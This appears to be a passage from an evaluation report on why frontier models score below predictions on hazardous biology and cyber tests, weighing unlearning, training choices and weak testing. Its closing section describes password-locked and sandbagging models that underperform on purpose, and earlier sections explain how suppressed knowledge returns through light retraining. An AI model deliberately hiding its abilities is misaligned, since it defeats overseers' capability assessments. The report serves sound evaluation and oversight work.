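RMU's mechanism also suggests that much of its effect is suppression. Li and colleagues' earlier version steered activations towards those of a novice, until they found that the direction hardly mattered and that the larger size of the activations caused the effect. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes RMU as flooding the model's internal processing with "junk" when the subject is hazardous. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant share of the knowledge, but not all of it, so some of the loss was evidently deeper.

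*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below its score with RMU, and lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. Everything the model had learned was still in its weights, so a score near chance can't show that the knowledge is gone, even when general ability is intact.

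More thorough questioning doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone either. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost the same outputs in both languages. When they trained both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had kept something useful that its outputs didn't reveal.

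### How quickly the knowledge returns

If a little further training brings a score back, the knowledge was probably there all along. The difficulty is that training on the removed subject can also teach it again. Deeb and Roger get round this by splitting a collection of unrelated facts into five groups. They unlearn all five, retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. The four groups contain no clues to the fifth, so any improvement has to come from knowledge that the model already had. They measure it as:

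recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

The experiments covered RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The material to be unlearned included the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Knowledge of the historical dates came back even after RMU had reduced accuracy on harmless material to 25%.

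The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on a four-option test, recovering 88% of that means scoring about 53%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so this is still 79% of the original model's ability above guessing.

Results differed for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of invented people and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, but it was still high with RMU. A developer that shows its method working on newly taught facts may therefore overstate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

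The retraining test can show that knowledge is present but can't prove that it is absent. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while keeping others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. But the test needs separate facts, and a skill such as coding doesn't divide up that way, so a reviewer can't learn much from it about a model's ability to write exploits.

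Later results also suggest that brief retraining can recover unlearned knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) starts with a Zephyr-7B model that scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions after a standard unlearning method. Brief retraining raised its score to 51%. In another test, retraining on 60 examples raised it to 63%, close to the 63.7% that Li and colleagues measured for the original model. Some of the gain could be new learning, because the examples came from the same benchmark, but 60 examples can't teach a model much biology. With a hardened version of the unlearning method, the model scored only 36% after retraining on the same 60 examples.

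Further training can restore unlearned knowledge even if it covers unrelated subjects. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a small amount of harmless, unrelated data did this. It concludes that fine-tuning methods typically mask abilities and leave the underlying patterns in the model largely untouched. If a developer makes a model unlearn hazardous biology and then trains it further for a product, that training could restore the knowledge without the developer noticing. A score from before that training may not describe the released model.

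Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, gives more durable results. Lee and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights to imitate an unlearned one. The new model picked up the visible behaviour without the hidden knowledge, and it relearned the removed subject far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. They also tried a version that uses less compute, which partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights and repairs them by imitation. At its strongest setting, this matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute.

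Those results come from removing Korean from some small language models and multiplication and division from others. In tests on WMDP with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the version of the method that needs less compute slowed the return of the knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by about 4.9 points on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since the imitation stage used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining. True removal after pretraining seems possible, but the evidence on hazardous knowledge is still limited.

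Many developers distil their smaller models from larger ones. If a developer unlearned hazardous knowledge from the larger model before distilling it, the smaller model's low score could be accurate even when the larger model's is not.

### The traces unlearning should leave

The most obvious sign of unlearning is a very large drop in scores on the hazardous subject with almost no change in general scores. The unlearning method RMU lowered biology scores by 33 to 45 points and MMLU scores by only one or two.

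Unlearning also damages harmless subjects closely related to the hazardous one. RMU left college biology and college computer science mostly intact, but greatly lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set because RMU worked better when that set had little in common with the text being unlearned, so the model wasn't trained to keep any particular parts of virology.

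They saw how much this damage can vary when they used RMU to remove ordinary school and university subjects from Zephyr-7B:

| Removed subject | Score on it | Related subject to keep | Score on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% |

The score above guessing fell by about three quarters in jurisprudence and about a fifth in econometrics. A reviewer who suspects unlearning should look at harmless questions very close to the hazardous topic, since the damage might not show up on a broad biology test.

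Open-ended answers can reveal more than multiple-choice ones. After unlearning, Yi-34B answered a hazardous biology question by repeating a couple of words over and over, which data filtering and refusal training wouldn't normally cause. But gibberish is mainly a sign of methods like RMU. A developer can also train a model to give wrong answers or say it doesn't know, which would look like ordinary ignorance or a refusal.

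Light training quickly restores knowledge that was suppressed, but not knowledge that was thoroughly filtered out of the text data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind after training on hundreds of millions of tokens about the missing subjects. But training also removes refusals quickly, so the developer should test for recovery on a version of the model that already complies with requests.

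Putting the answer in the prompt may also help, since the filtered models could use it but those with circuit breaking could not. RMU disrupts a model's processing in much the same way as circuit breaking, so an RMU model would probably fail too. A distilled model might succeed, and so could look just like a filtered one.

Unlike filtering, unlearning can give versions from the same pretraining run different scores, because a developer can do it at any stage after pretraining. If the developer made its helpful-only version before unlearning, that version will score normally and the released version will score low. If it made the helpful-only version after unlearning, the extra training may have restored some of the knowledge. The developer should still have the model from just before unlearning, so it can report the scores from before and after.

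### Whether unlearning is a likely explanation

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has used unlearning on a model it released. In the experiments above, researchers modified open models themselves, and none of the results documents a developer doing this to its own product. A developer that had done so would have good reason to mention it, because unlearning could be presented as a safeguard. Unless the developer reports unlearning in the system card for the tested version, a reviewer should give this explanation less weight than refusals or ordinary unevenness.

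Some published scores are direct evidence against unlearning. GPT-6 Astra's normal WMDP score of 84.8% is hard to reconcile with effective unlearning of the subjects in that test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored more than twice as high as human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so its developer had not removed practical virology as a whole from the version it tested, though it could have removed something narrower.

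Unlearning is also more plausible for biology than for other fields. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit was worth the loss of general ability. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge, so removing it would make the model worse for legitimate customers. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild an ability from harmless parts, for instance by working out an exploit from basic programming concepts. A model could forget facts about hacking tools and still find a flaw in a program, so evaluators would need separate evidence that unlearning had affected this ability before using it to explain a low score on CyberGym.

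### Whether suppressed knowledge counts as absent

Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. They argue that a jailbreak gets a model to share what it knows, so it achieves little if the model can't produce the hazardous knowledge. Some services let customers fine-tune a model, which could bring the knowledge back, but the developer can repeat the unlearning before the customer uses the fine-tuned model. On this view, any traces of the knowledge left in the weights matter little because users can't directly access the weights.

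Deeb and Roger accept part of this. They say that safety doesn't strictly require removing the knowledge, since making it hard enough to reach could be sufficient. But they worry that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach, because nobody can try every jailbreak. If the knowledge is gone, a developer doesn't have to anticipate every attack.

For a closed model, it makes sense to treat suppression as a safeguard. It may reduce what users can get out of the model, and a developer can claim credit for that if the suppression survives serious attempts to break it. But like a refusal, it shouldn't count as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Someone could steal the weights and undo the suppression. The developer may also keep the original model in use, as Li and colleagues recommend, giving it to approved researchers and security professionals while everyone else gets the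 unlearned one. The unlearned model's score doesn't measure what those approved users can get from the original.

Suppose a model is predicted to score 70% on a hazardous biology test, scores 30% after unlearning, and returns to 65% after light training on separate facts. Its ability gap is then at most 5 points, so the measurement gap accounts for at least 35 of the 40 missing points.

There is much less room for dispute when the weights are public, because anyone can download the model and train it further, and the developer can't unlearn the knowledge again. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning an unlearned Mistral 7B on the cyber forget set restored its cyber score, and they say that RMU doesn't address this risk. For an open model, a reviewer should use the score after retraining to estimate ability. If the developer hasn't measured that score, the reviewer should assume the knowledge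 is still there.

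## Checking whether the developer trained the model differently in the tested domain

A model can score low on a dangerous-capability test even if nobody removed knowledge from it. The developer may have given it less practice at that kind of task than other models get, or may have tried to suppress the ability during training. Both lower the score without causing refusals, and both are easy to claim because developers publish very little about what they train their models to do.

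### How practice shapes a capability profile

After pretraining, developers post-train the model to turn it from a text predictor into a useful assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic checker scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. A coding task might come with tests that the program has to pass, and a cyber task with a vulnerable program and a checker that looks for a crash. Models tend to get best at the kinds of tasks they practise, so the developer's choice of tasks strongly influences which domains a model is strong in.

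A developer can leave a domain out of this mix. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any cyber skill the model shows probably comes from general improvement. It says much the same about Claude Opus 5.

A developer can give a model a fair amount of cyber practice without planning to. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, found that cyber material and vulnerability-research tasks had entered its training data and reinforcement learning environments, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

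### Why the prediction comes out too high

Extra practice in a domain works like a bonus to the model's ability on tests in that domain. If T is the size of the bonus in index points, the formula for the expected score becomes:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C + T − D)))

Suppose a test has a slope of 0.1, and all of a reviewer's comparison models had cyber training worth 5 points of general capability on it. If the reviewer doesn't know about the training, the fitted difficulty will be 5 points too low. A model without the training, whose general capability equals the test's real difficulty, should score 50%. The reviewer predicts 62% and finds a 12-percentage-point shortfall, although the model is as good at cyber tasks as its general capability implies.

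If only half the comparison models had the training, the prediction would be about 56%. Trained models would tend to score 6 points above their predictions and untrained ones 6 points below. These gaps would increase the typical prediction error, so a 6-point shortfall would look unremarkable. The comparison is most misleading when nearly all the comparison models had the training, because the typical error then looks small and the untrained model stands out.

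Specialised models make this worse because adding one to the data used to fit a test in its domain raises the predicted score for every general-purpose model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI released one such model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers in November 2026. Another is the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for biology to estimate worst-case risks. A reviewer should leave such models out or fit them separately.

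### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, is the clearest case of Anthropic trying to lower one dangerous ability in a Claude model. Anthropic wanted to test new cyber safeguards on models weaker than Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 was the first of these. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other capabilities.

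Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it tried to do this or how much difference the attempt made. The experiment may have had no effect, so a reviewer has to look for one in the scores.

The Opus 4.8 system card has the most useful figures because it compares three models without safeguards. The last column of the table is a check on Opus 4.7. In the logistic formula, the logarithm of a model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) rises linearly with its index, so we can draw a line through the results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and use it to predict Opus 4.7's score. The formula is only an approximation for ExploitBench, which counts capabilities out of sixteen.

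| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Prediction for Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 | |
| Firefox, working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% | 1.9% |
| Firefox, at least half credit | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% | 56% |
| ExploitBench, with prompts to continue | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 | 3.6 |
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% | 76% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Opus 4.7 is 4.2 AECI points behind Mythos Preview, but it trails by 10 percentage points on CyberGym and by almost 70 on working Firefox exploits. Someone who saw only one of these tests could conclude that Opus 4.7 is slightly worse at hacking than Mythos Preview or that it can barely hack at all, depending on which test they saw.

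### Whether the deliberate reduction explains the gap

If the reduction had worked well, Opus 4.7 should fall clearly below the line through the other two models. It doesn't do so on working Firefox exploits or ExploitBench. On CyberGym it is about 3 points below the line, or 1.5 standard errors after accounting for the uncertainty in all three scores.

The exception is Opus 4.7's half-credit score on Firefox, which is about 21 points below the prediction, or more than three standard errors. That looks like real evidence of a reduction, but it is less certain than it seems because the 250 trials aren't independent. They cover 50 types of crash with five attempts each. The score itself is also in some doubt. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's summary of the model's system card, gives 45.2% for partial success, which would halve the shortfall.

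OSS-Fuzz, the test on fully patched software, shows no sign of a reduction either. Anthropic judged the two Opus models roughly equal on it, although Opus 4.7 reached 0.8 on three targets and Opus 4.8 never exceeded 0.6.

Opus 4.7's score on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, however, rose to 64.3% from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. thezvi reports that the score on CyberGym, which tests bug-finding, went from 74% to 73% between the same two models. Getting much better at coding and no better at finding bugs is roughly what we would expect if the developer had successfully reduced the model's cyber capabilities.

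This depends on which Opus 4.6 score the reviewer uses. The Mythos Preview card (*Section 3*, as copied by hugobowne) gave Opus 4.6 only 67% on CyberGym, so by that figure Opus 4.7 improved by 6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has about 65% in both the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 cards, so whatever changed Opus 4.6's score did not affect every model. In thezvi's figures, partial success on the Firefox test also rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reduction.

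Even on generous assumptions, the reduction can't explain most of the gap to Mythos Preview. If Anthropic made no similar reduction to Opus 4.8, and the reduction caused the whole difference between the two Opus models, it would account for 7.6 of the 69.6 missing points on working Firefox exploits and 1.79 of the 6.24 missing capabilities on ExploitBench. It would account for more than half of the gap on CyberGym, but that gap is small. If Opus 4.8 did have a similar reduction, these figures would be too low, and comparing the two Opus models would reveal little.

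### Steep tests and a strong comparison model

A simpler explanation is that exploit writing improves very quickly as general ability rises. Judging by the scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, a model would need to gain only about 2 AECI points to go from 25% to 75% on working Firefox exploits. On CyberGym, the same change would take about 22 points.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a working exploit needs many steps to succeed in a row, so small improvements in each step multiply. If an exploit had twenty equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from 88.6% to 98.3% would raise the overall rate from about 9% to 71%, roughly the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

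In the Firefox test, however, the models differ mainly in turning control of a processor register into a working attack. Opus 4.8 finished the exploit in 13% of the trials in which it got at least half credit, while Mythos Preview finished it in 82% of its own such trials. This gap could come from several hard steps in the final stage or from targeted practice at exploit development.

Mythos Preview may be unusually good at cyber for a model of its general ability, which would make the Opus models look weak by comparison. Anthropic calls the model a "step-change" in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber also seems to support this. But Anthropic found that the model was above its earlier trend in general ability too, so some of that lead could come from general ability.

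A reviewer can test this by leaving Mythos Preview out of the fit. Extending the line through the two Opus models gives a prediction that Mythos Preview will produce a working Firefox exploit in about 86% of trials. It did so in 71%, so by this measure it is no stronger than expected. But the prediction depends on Opus 4.7's three successes in 250 trials. If that model's real success rate were 3.5%, which is possible given so few successes, the prediction would drop to about 41%, and Mythos Preview's result would be 30 percentage points above it.

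The index is uncertain as well. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic says its greatest source of uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight. If the model's true AECI were 161 instead of 158.3, the slope between it and Opus 4.8 would be about half as steep.

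If Anthropic reduced cyber ability in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is unusually strong, the lowest point moves down and the highest moves up, with Opus 4.8 in between. The three points would still lie close to a straight line, but the line would be steeper. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the steep relation is real. A real steep relation is still the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, and the deliberate reduction probably played a minor part at most.

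Newer models from the same developer provide limited evidence. Claude Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on exploit development and only modestly above Mythos Preview. But the two Mythos models may share much of their training, so Mythos 5 may share any special strength that Mythos Preview has in this domain. Models from other developers at about the same general capability level would be better evidence. If they also write working exploits in most trials, exploit-development scores probably rise steeply with general capability for all developers. If they score far below Mythos Preview, then Mythos Preview is unusually strong at exploit development for its general capability.

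### Paired models and training snapshots

The clearest way to measure the effect of a training choice is to train the same model with and without it. Moonshot did something close to this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures.

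The score dropped by only 9.5 points, but the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The unrestricted version had 9.5 successes per failure and the released one had 4.3, so the odds of success fell by a factor of 2.2. On a harder test with the same slope, where the unrestricted model scored 50%, an equal loss of ability would lower its score by 19 points.

Undoing a reduction as large as Moonshot's would raise Opus 4.7's Firefox exploit rate from 1.2% to 2.6% and its ExploitBench score from 3.66 to about 6.4, both still well below Mythos Preview. It would also raise its CyberGym score from 73% to 86%, above Mythos Preview's 83%. A generally weaker model seems unlikely to score higher than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's reduction was probably smaller than Moonshot's, at least for the skills CyberGym tests. This is only a rough plausibility check, because the tests differ and nobody has shown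 that a reduction affects all of them by the same factor.

Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures in its comparison. Moonshot removed both training data and practice tasks, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The released model still outperformed its predecessor on the cyber test, so a reviewer who compared only successive releases would have seen no sign that Moonshot had removed anything from training.

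Comparing a pair of models shows how a training choice affected the score, but further training may undo the effect, as with unlearning. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so users can train it further, and its 81% is only a lower bound on what a determined user could get out of it.

Evaluating snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, costs less than training a second large model for comparison. Anthropic already evaluates multiple snapshots for its risk assessments and considers the trends between them. If Anthropic reduced the model's cyber ability at a particular stage, CyberGym scores should stall or fall at that stage while ordinary coding scores keep rising. If exploit writing instead depends steeply on general ability, both scores should rise, with CyberGym scores starting late and then climbing fast.

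If the developer never included cyber practice, the snapshots would show no such moment. Cyber scores would rise slowly throughout, as they might in a model that is weak at cyber for some other reason. To tell these cases apart, the developer would need to train two smaller models, one with the cyber tasks and one without.

### When leaving out a domain fails to explain a score

Claude Sonnet 5 shows how little a statement about training can settle. Anthropic compared it with Sonnet 4.6, with safeguards off for both:

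| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| ExploitBench, with prompts to continue | 3.07 | 4.18 |
| Firefox, at least half credit | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 31.6% | 54.5% |

Sonnet 5 scored 12.5 points lower than its predecessor on CyberGym, a drop of about seven standard errors, so chance can't explain it. A lack of cyber training doesn't fit the results either, because Sonnet 5 did much better than its predecessor on OSS-Fuzz, which also requires the model to find vulnerabilities and gives less guidance than CyberGym. The Firefox gain is small enough to be noise.

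Something more specific must have lowered the CyberGym score. Anthropic may have trained Sonnet 4.6 on similar tasks, or the test setup may have suited Sonnet 5 badly. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, and it didn't calculate an AECI for Sonnet 5, so outsiders can't use that index to calculate the shortfall.

Opus 4.7 can also be roughly checked against Sonnet 5, which is weaker on four of Anthropic's five automated tests of AI research and which Anthropic did not deliberately train on cyber tasks. Sonnet 5 still scored higher on ExploitBench, 4.18 against 3.66, as one might expect if Anthropic had suppressed exploit writing in Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 scored far higher on CyberGym and got at least half credit on the Firefox test more than twice as often, so if the reduction had any effect, it was narrow.

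Comparisons across system cards need care because the cards can disagree about the same result. The Opus 4.8 card says Opus 4.8 failed to score on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, while the Sonnet 5 card puts that figure at 38.5%. The two add up to exactly 100%, so one card has probably swapped successes and failures. Sonnet 5 failed on 45.5% of targets, which is better than Opus 4.8 if the Opus 4.8 card is right and worse if the Sonnet 5 card is right.

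### The incentive to explain a low score afterwards

A developer whose model scores surprisingly low has an incentive to attribute the score to training, because that explanation sounds responsible, takes little effort to give and is almost impossible for an outsider to disprove. The training summaries on Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub describe "substantial post-training" without listing the domains it covered, so they are consistent with nearly any account of the training mix.

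Regulation can give developers another reason to want a low score. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced offensive abilities. These reductions may well be real, but a developer that wants to sell its model abroad now benefits from a low cyber score, so it has less reason to test hard.

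Tencent says it filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing when training its Hy4 model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. A reviewer would therefore expect the model to be weak at writing exploits and closer to normal at defensive work such as fixing insecure code. The article gives no scores, so a reviewer can't use it to check whether the filtering worked. Moonshot's claim is stronger because it includes a number for the version that kept the cyber material.

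An explanation for low scores is more credible if the developer gives it before seeing them. Anthropic disclosed its experiment with Opus 4.7 in the launch announcement, so it can't have invented the explanation in response to later criticism. But it had presumably seen the scores by then, and it never specified how large the effect should be. A developer could provide much stronger evidence by recording, before it runs the tests, which tasks it left out of training or suppressed and which scores it expects to fall. If scores then fell on those tests but not on the others, the result would support the explanation, because the prediction could have been wrong.

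Without a record like that or a paired model, a reviewer should treat different training as a possible cause of the shortfall but give it little weight. The low score might still be accurate, but the developer's account of its training isn't evidence that it is, and weak testing could have produced the same score.

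## Telling these causes apart from weak testing

Even a careful developer can test a model poorly, because the tools, budget and task wording that suited the last model may not suit the new one. A model can score zero on a task because it lacks the skill or because the test didn't provide a tool it needed. To find out which, the developer or an outside tester has to change the test and see whether the score moves closer to the prediction.

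### How a weak test lowers a score

The most obvious fault in a weak test is a missing tool. Someone hunting for software flaws would use a debugger, and someone planning laboratory work would use a reference source. A model tested without these tools has to rely on reasoning and memory.

Long tasks also run into limits on tokens, steps or time. A model attacking a program may read code for a long time, try an idea that fails and start on another. If it reaches a limit before it gets to the idea that would have worked, it gets the same score as a model that had no ideas left.

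The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

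The higher figure is fairer only if an attacker could try again and recognise success. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, and can restart as often as they like when attacking a copy of a program on their own machine, but a live login page may lock them out after a few failures. Advice on growing a virus is much harder to check, so ten answers may be of little use to a novice if only one is good.

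Ordinary problems with prompts and answer formats also lower scores. A model may stop early because it wasn't told it could continue, or write a correct answer in a sentence when the grader accepts only a number. An answer the grader can't read lowers the score just as a refusal does. Stein-Perlman lists missing tools, giving up early and badly formatted answers among the faults in developers' tests, and notes that real users can fix them.

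### How much better testing adds

The best recent measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave models much larger token budgets than usual, summarised a model's earlier work when it grew too long for the model to read at once, and let models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain for six models when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the new limit. The last column divides each gain by the logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

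| Benchmark | Usual budget | New limit | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
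| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

TerminalBench's small gain came from a budget increase of only 37%. For the size of the increase, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath. HealthBench barely improved with 625 times the usual budget. FrontierMath's 11.7-point gain is uncertain because the team used only twelve problems, so the gain amounts to less than one and a half problems.

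Cyber tasks seem especially sensitive to token budget. The researchers also had results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden string. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even these scores are lower bounds.

Repeated submissions added 6 to 17 points on the five benchmarks in the table. Part of this gain comes from extra guessing, since the team gave credit if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it wasn't. A developer that reports only the larger gain assumes an attacker can reliably check answers.

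Newer models usually scored higher with large token budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A fixed budget can therefore cause a shortfall even if the test hasn't changed. If a reviewer predicts a cyber score from older models that gained little from extra tokens, a new model that would have benefited from them will score below its prediction even though its ability is normal.

Better agent software can also have a large effect. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised a model's score by more than 40% on InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from a high-school competition. This gain is relative, so a 40% improvement would take a score from 50% to 70%. The researchers used the equivalent of eight hours on one graphics processor.

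Earlier gains were larger still. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) says that Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory-corruption task, and a Google team reached 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent. On InterCode CTF, five weeks' work raised the score from a published best of 40% to 92%. These results date from 2024, when agent software was cruder, so a reviewer shouldn't expect similar work to raise a developer's test scores this much today.

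Two testers can also get very different scores from the same model. Stein-Perlman reports that on part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and METR measured 0.51. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's setup, a gain one-tenth the size of the gap between the two testers. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so weak testing may not explain the whole gap.

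### What each cause predicts

The table starts from a low score for a safety-trained model and changes one thing at a time. The entries describe the score on the dangerous-capability test, except those under "Harmless neighbouring skill", which describe the score on a separate test. Some entries are based on the experiments already described. Others, such as the effect of extra attempts on a model with filtered data, are based only on reasoning.

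| Cause | Helpful-only version | Documents supplied | More budget and attempts | Fine-tuning on the task | Harmless neighbouring skill | Outsiders repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Rises | Stays low | Little change, though some retries may get an answer | Rises fast | Normal | Low unless they use a helpful-only version |
| Filtering | Stays low | Rises if the facts are in them | Little change | Rises slowly in text models | Normal or slightly low | Stays low |
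| Unlearning | Depends on when the developer made it | Often stays low | Little change | Usually rises fast | Low if very close to the subject | Low unless they retrain the model |
| Domain training | Stays low | Small rise | Some rise | Rises with practice | Low if it needs the same practice | Stays low |
| Uneven ability | Stays low | Small rise, more if facts are missing | Some rise | Rises with practice | Usually low | Stays low |
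| Weak testing | Stays low in the same setup | Rises if search was missing | Rises if these were too small | Rises, often fast | Low in the same setup | Rises if their setup is better |

Testing a helpful-only version of the model distinguishes refusals from most other causes of a low score. But if that version also scores low, weak testing remains as plausible as before, because the developer probably tested both versions with the same tools and budget.

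Giving the model documents is most useful for biology, where it can distinguish missing knowledge from refusals. It is less informative for exploit writing, where the hard part is usually using the facts, and for any test where the documents give away the answer.

The most direct check for weak testing is to repeat the test with a larger budget and see whether the shortfall shrinks. A higher score isn't enough, because nearly every model does better with more attempts, including one that is bad at the task. Suppose a larger budget raises the invented cyber model from 42% to 52%, and raises the comparison models enough to lift its predicted score from 60% to 70%. The model has gained 10 points but is still 18 points below the prediction. The smaller budget lowered every model's score, so it doesn't explain why this one fell behind.

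If raising the token budget doesn't change the score, the budget probably wasn't the problem, but the test could still be weak in other ways. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a flat curve can come from the way the testers ran the model. On their simulated 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both stopped improving before the limit of 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have run out of ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

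A tester who checks the setup with harmless tasks should choose ones that need the same tools, take about as long and have the same answer format as the dangerous ones. Ordinary debugging in the same terminal would work for many cyber tests. If the model scores as predicted on the harmless tasks, the setup evidently works for that model, and a cause specific to the dangerous subject becomes more likely. If it scores below prediction on both sets of tasks, the setup could be at fault or the model could be poor at long tasks in general. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

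If outsiders test the same version of the model with better tools and the shortfall disappears, the developer's test was almost certainly too weak. Finding the same shortfall is weaker evidence that the developer's test was adequate, because both teams may have used the benchmark's standard agent software, whose faults could have lowered both scores.

### Fine-tuning can teach as well as reveal

Fine-tuning raises the score whatever the cause, so the amount of training needed is more informative than the rise itself. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the abilities without the password. As with unlearned knowledge, recovery after so little training suggests that the model had the ability all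 along.

But a few examples can also teach a model what kind of answer the test requires, so fast recovery is consistent with suppressed knowledge, sandbagging or a bad prompt. In all three cases, the original score understated the model's ability, and the developer should replace it with the higher one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration fully restored the sandbagging models' performance but sometimes raised harmless models' scores too.

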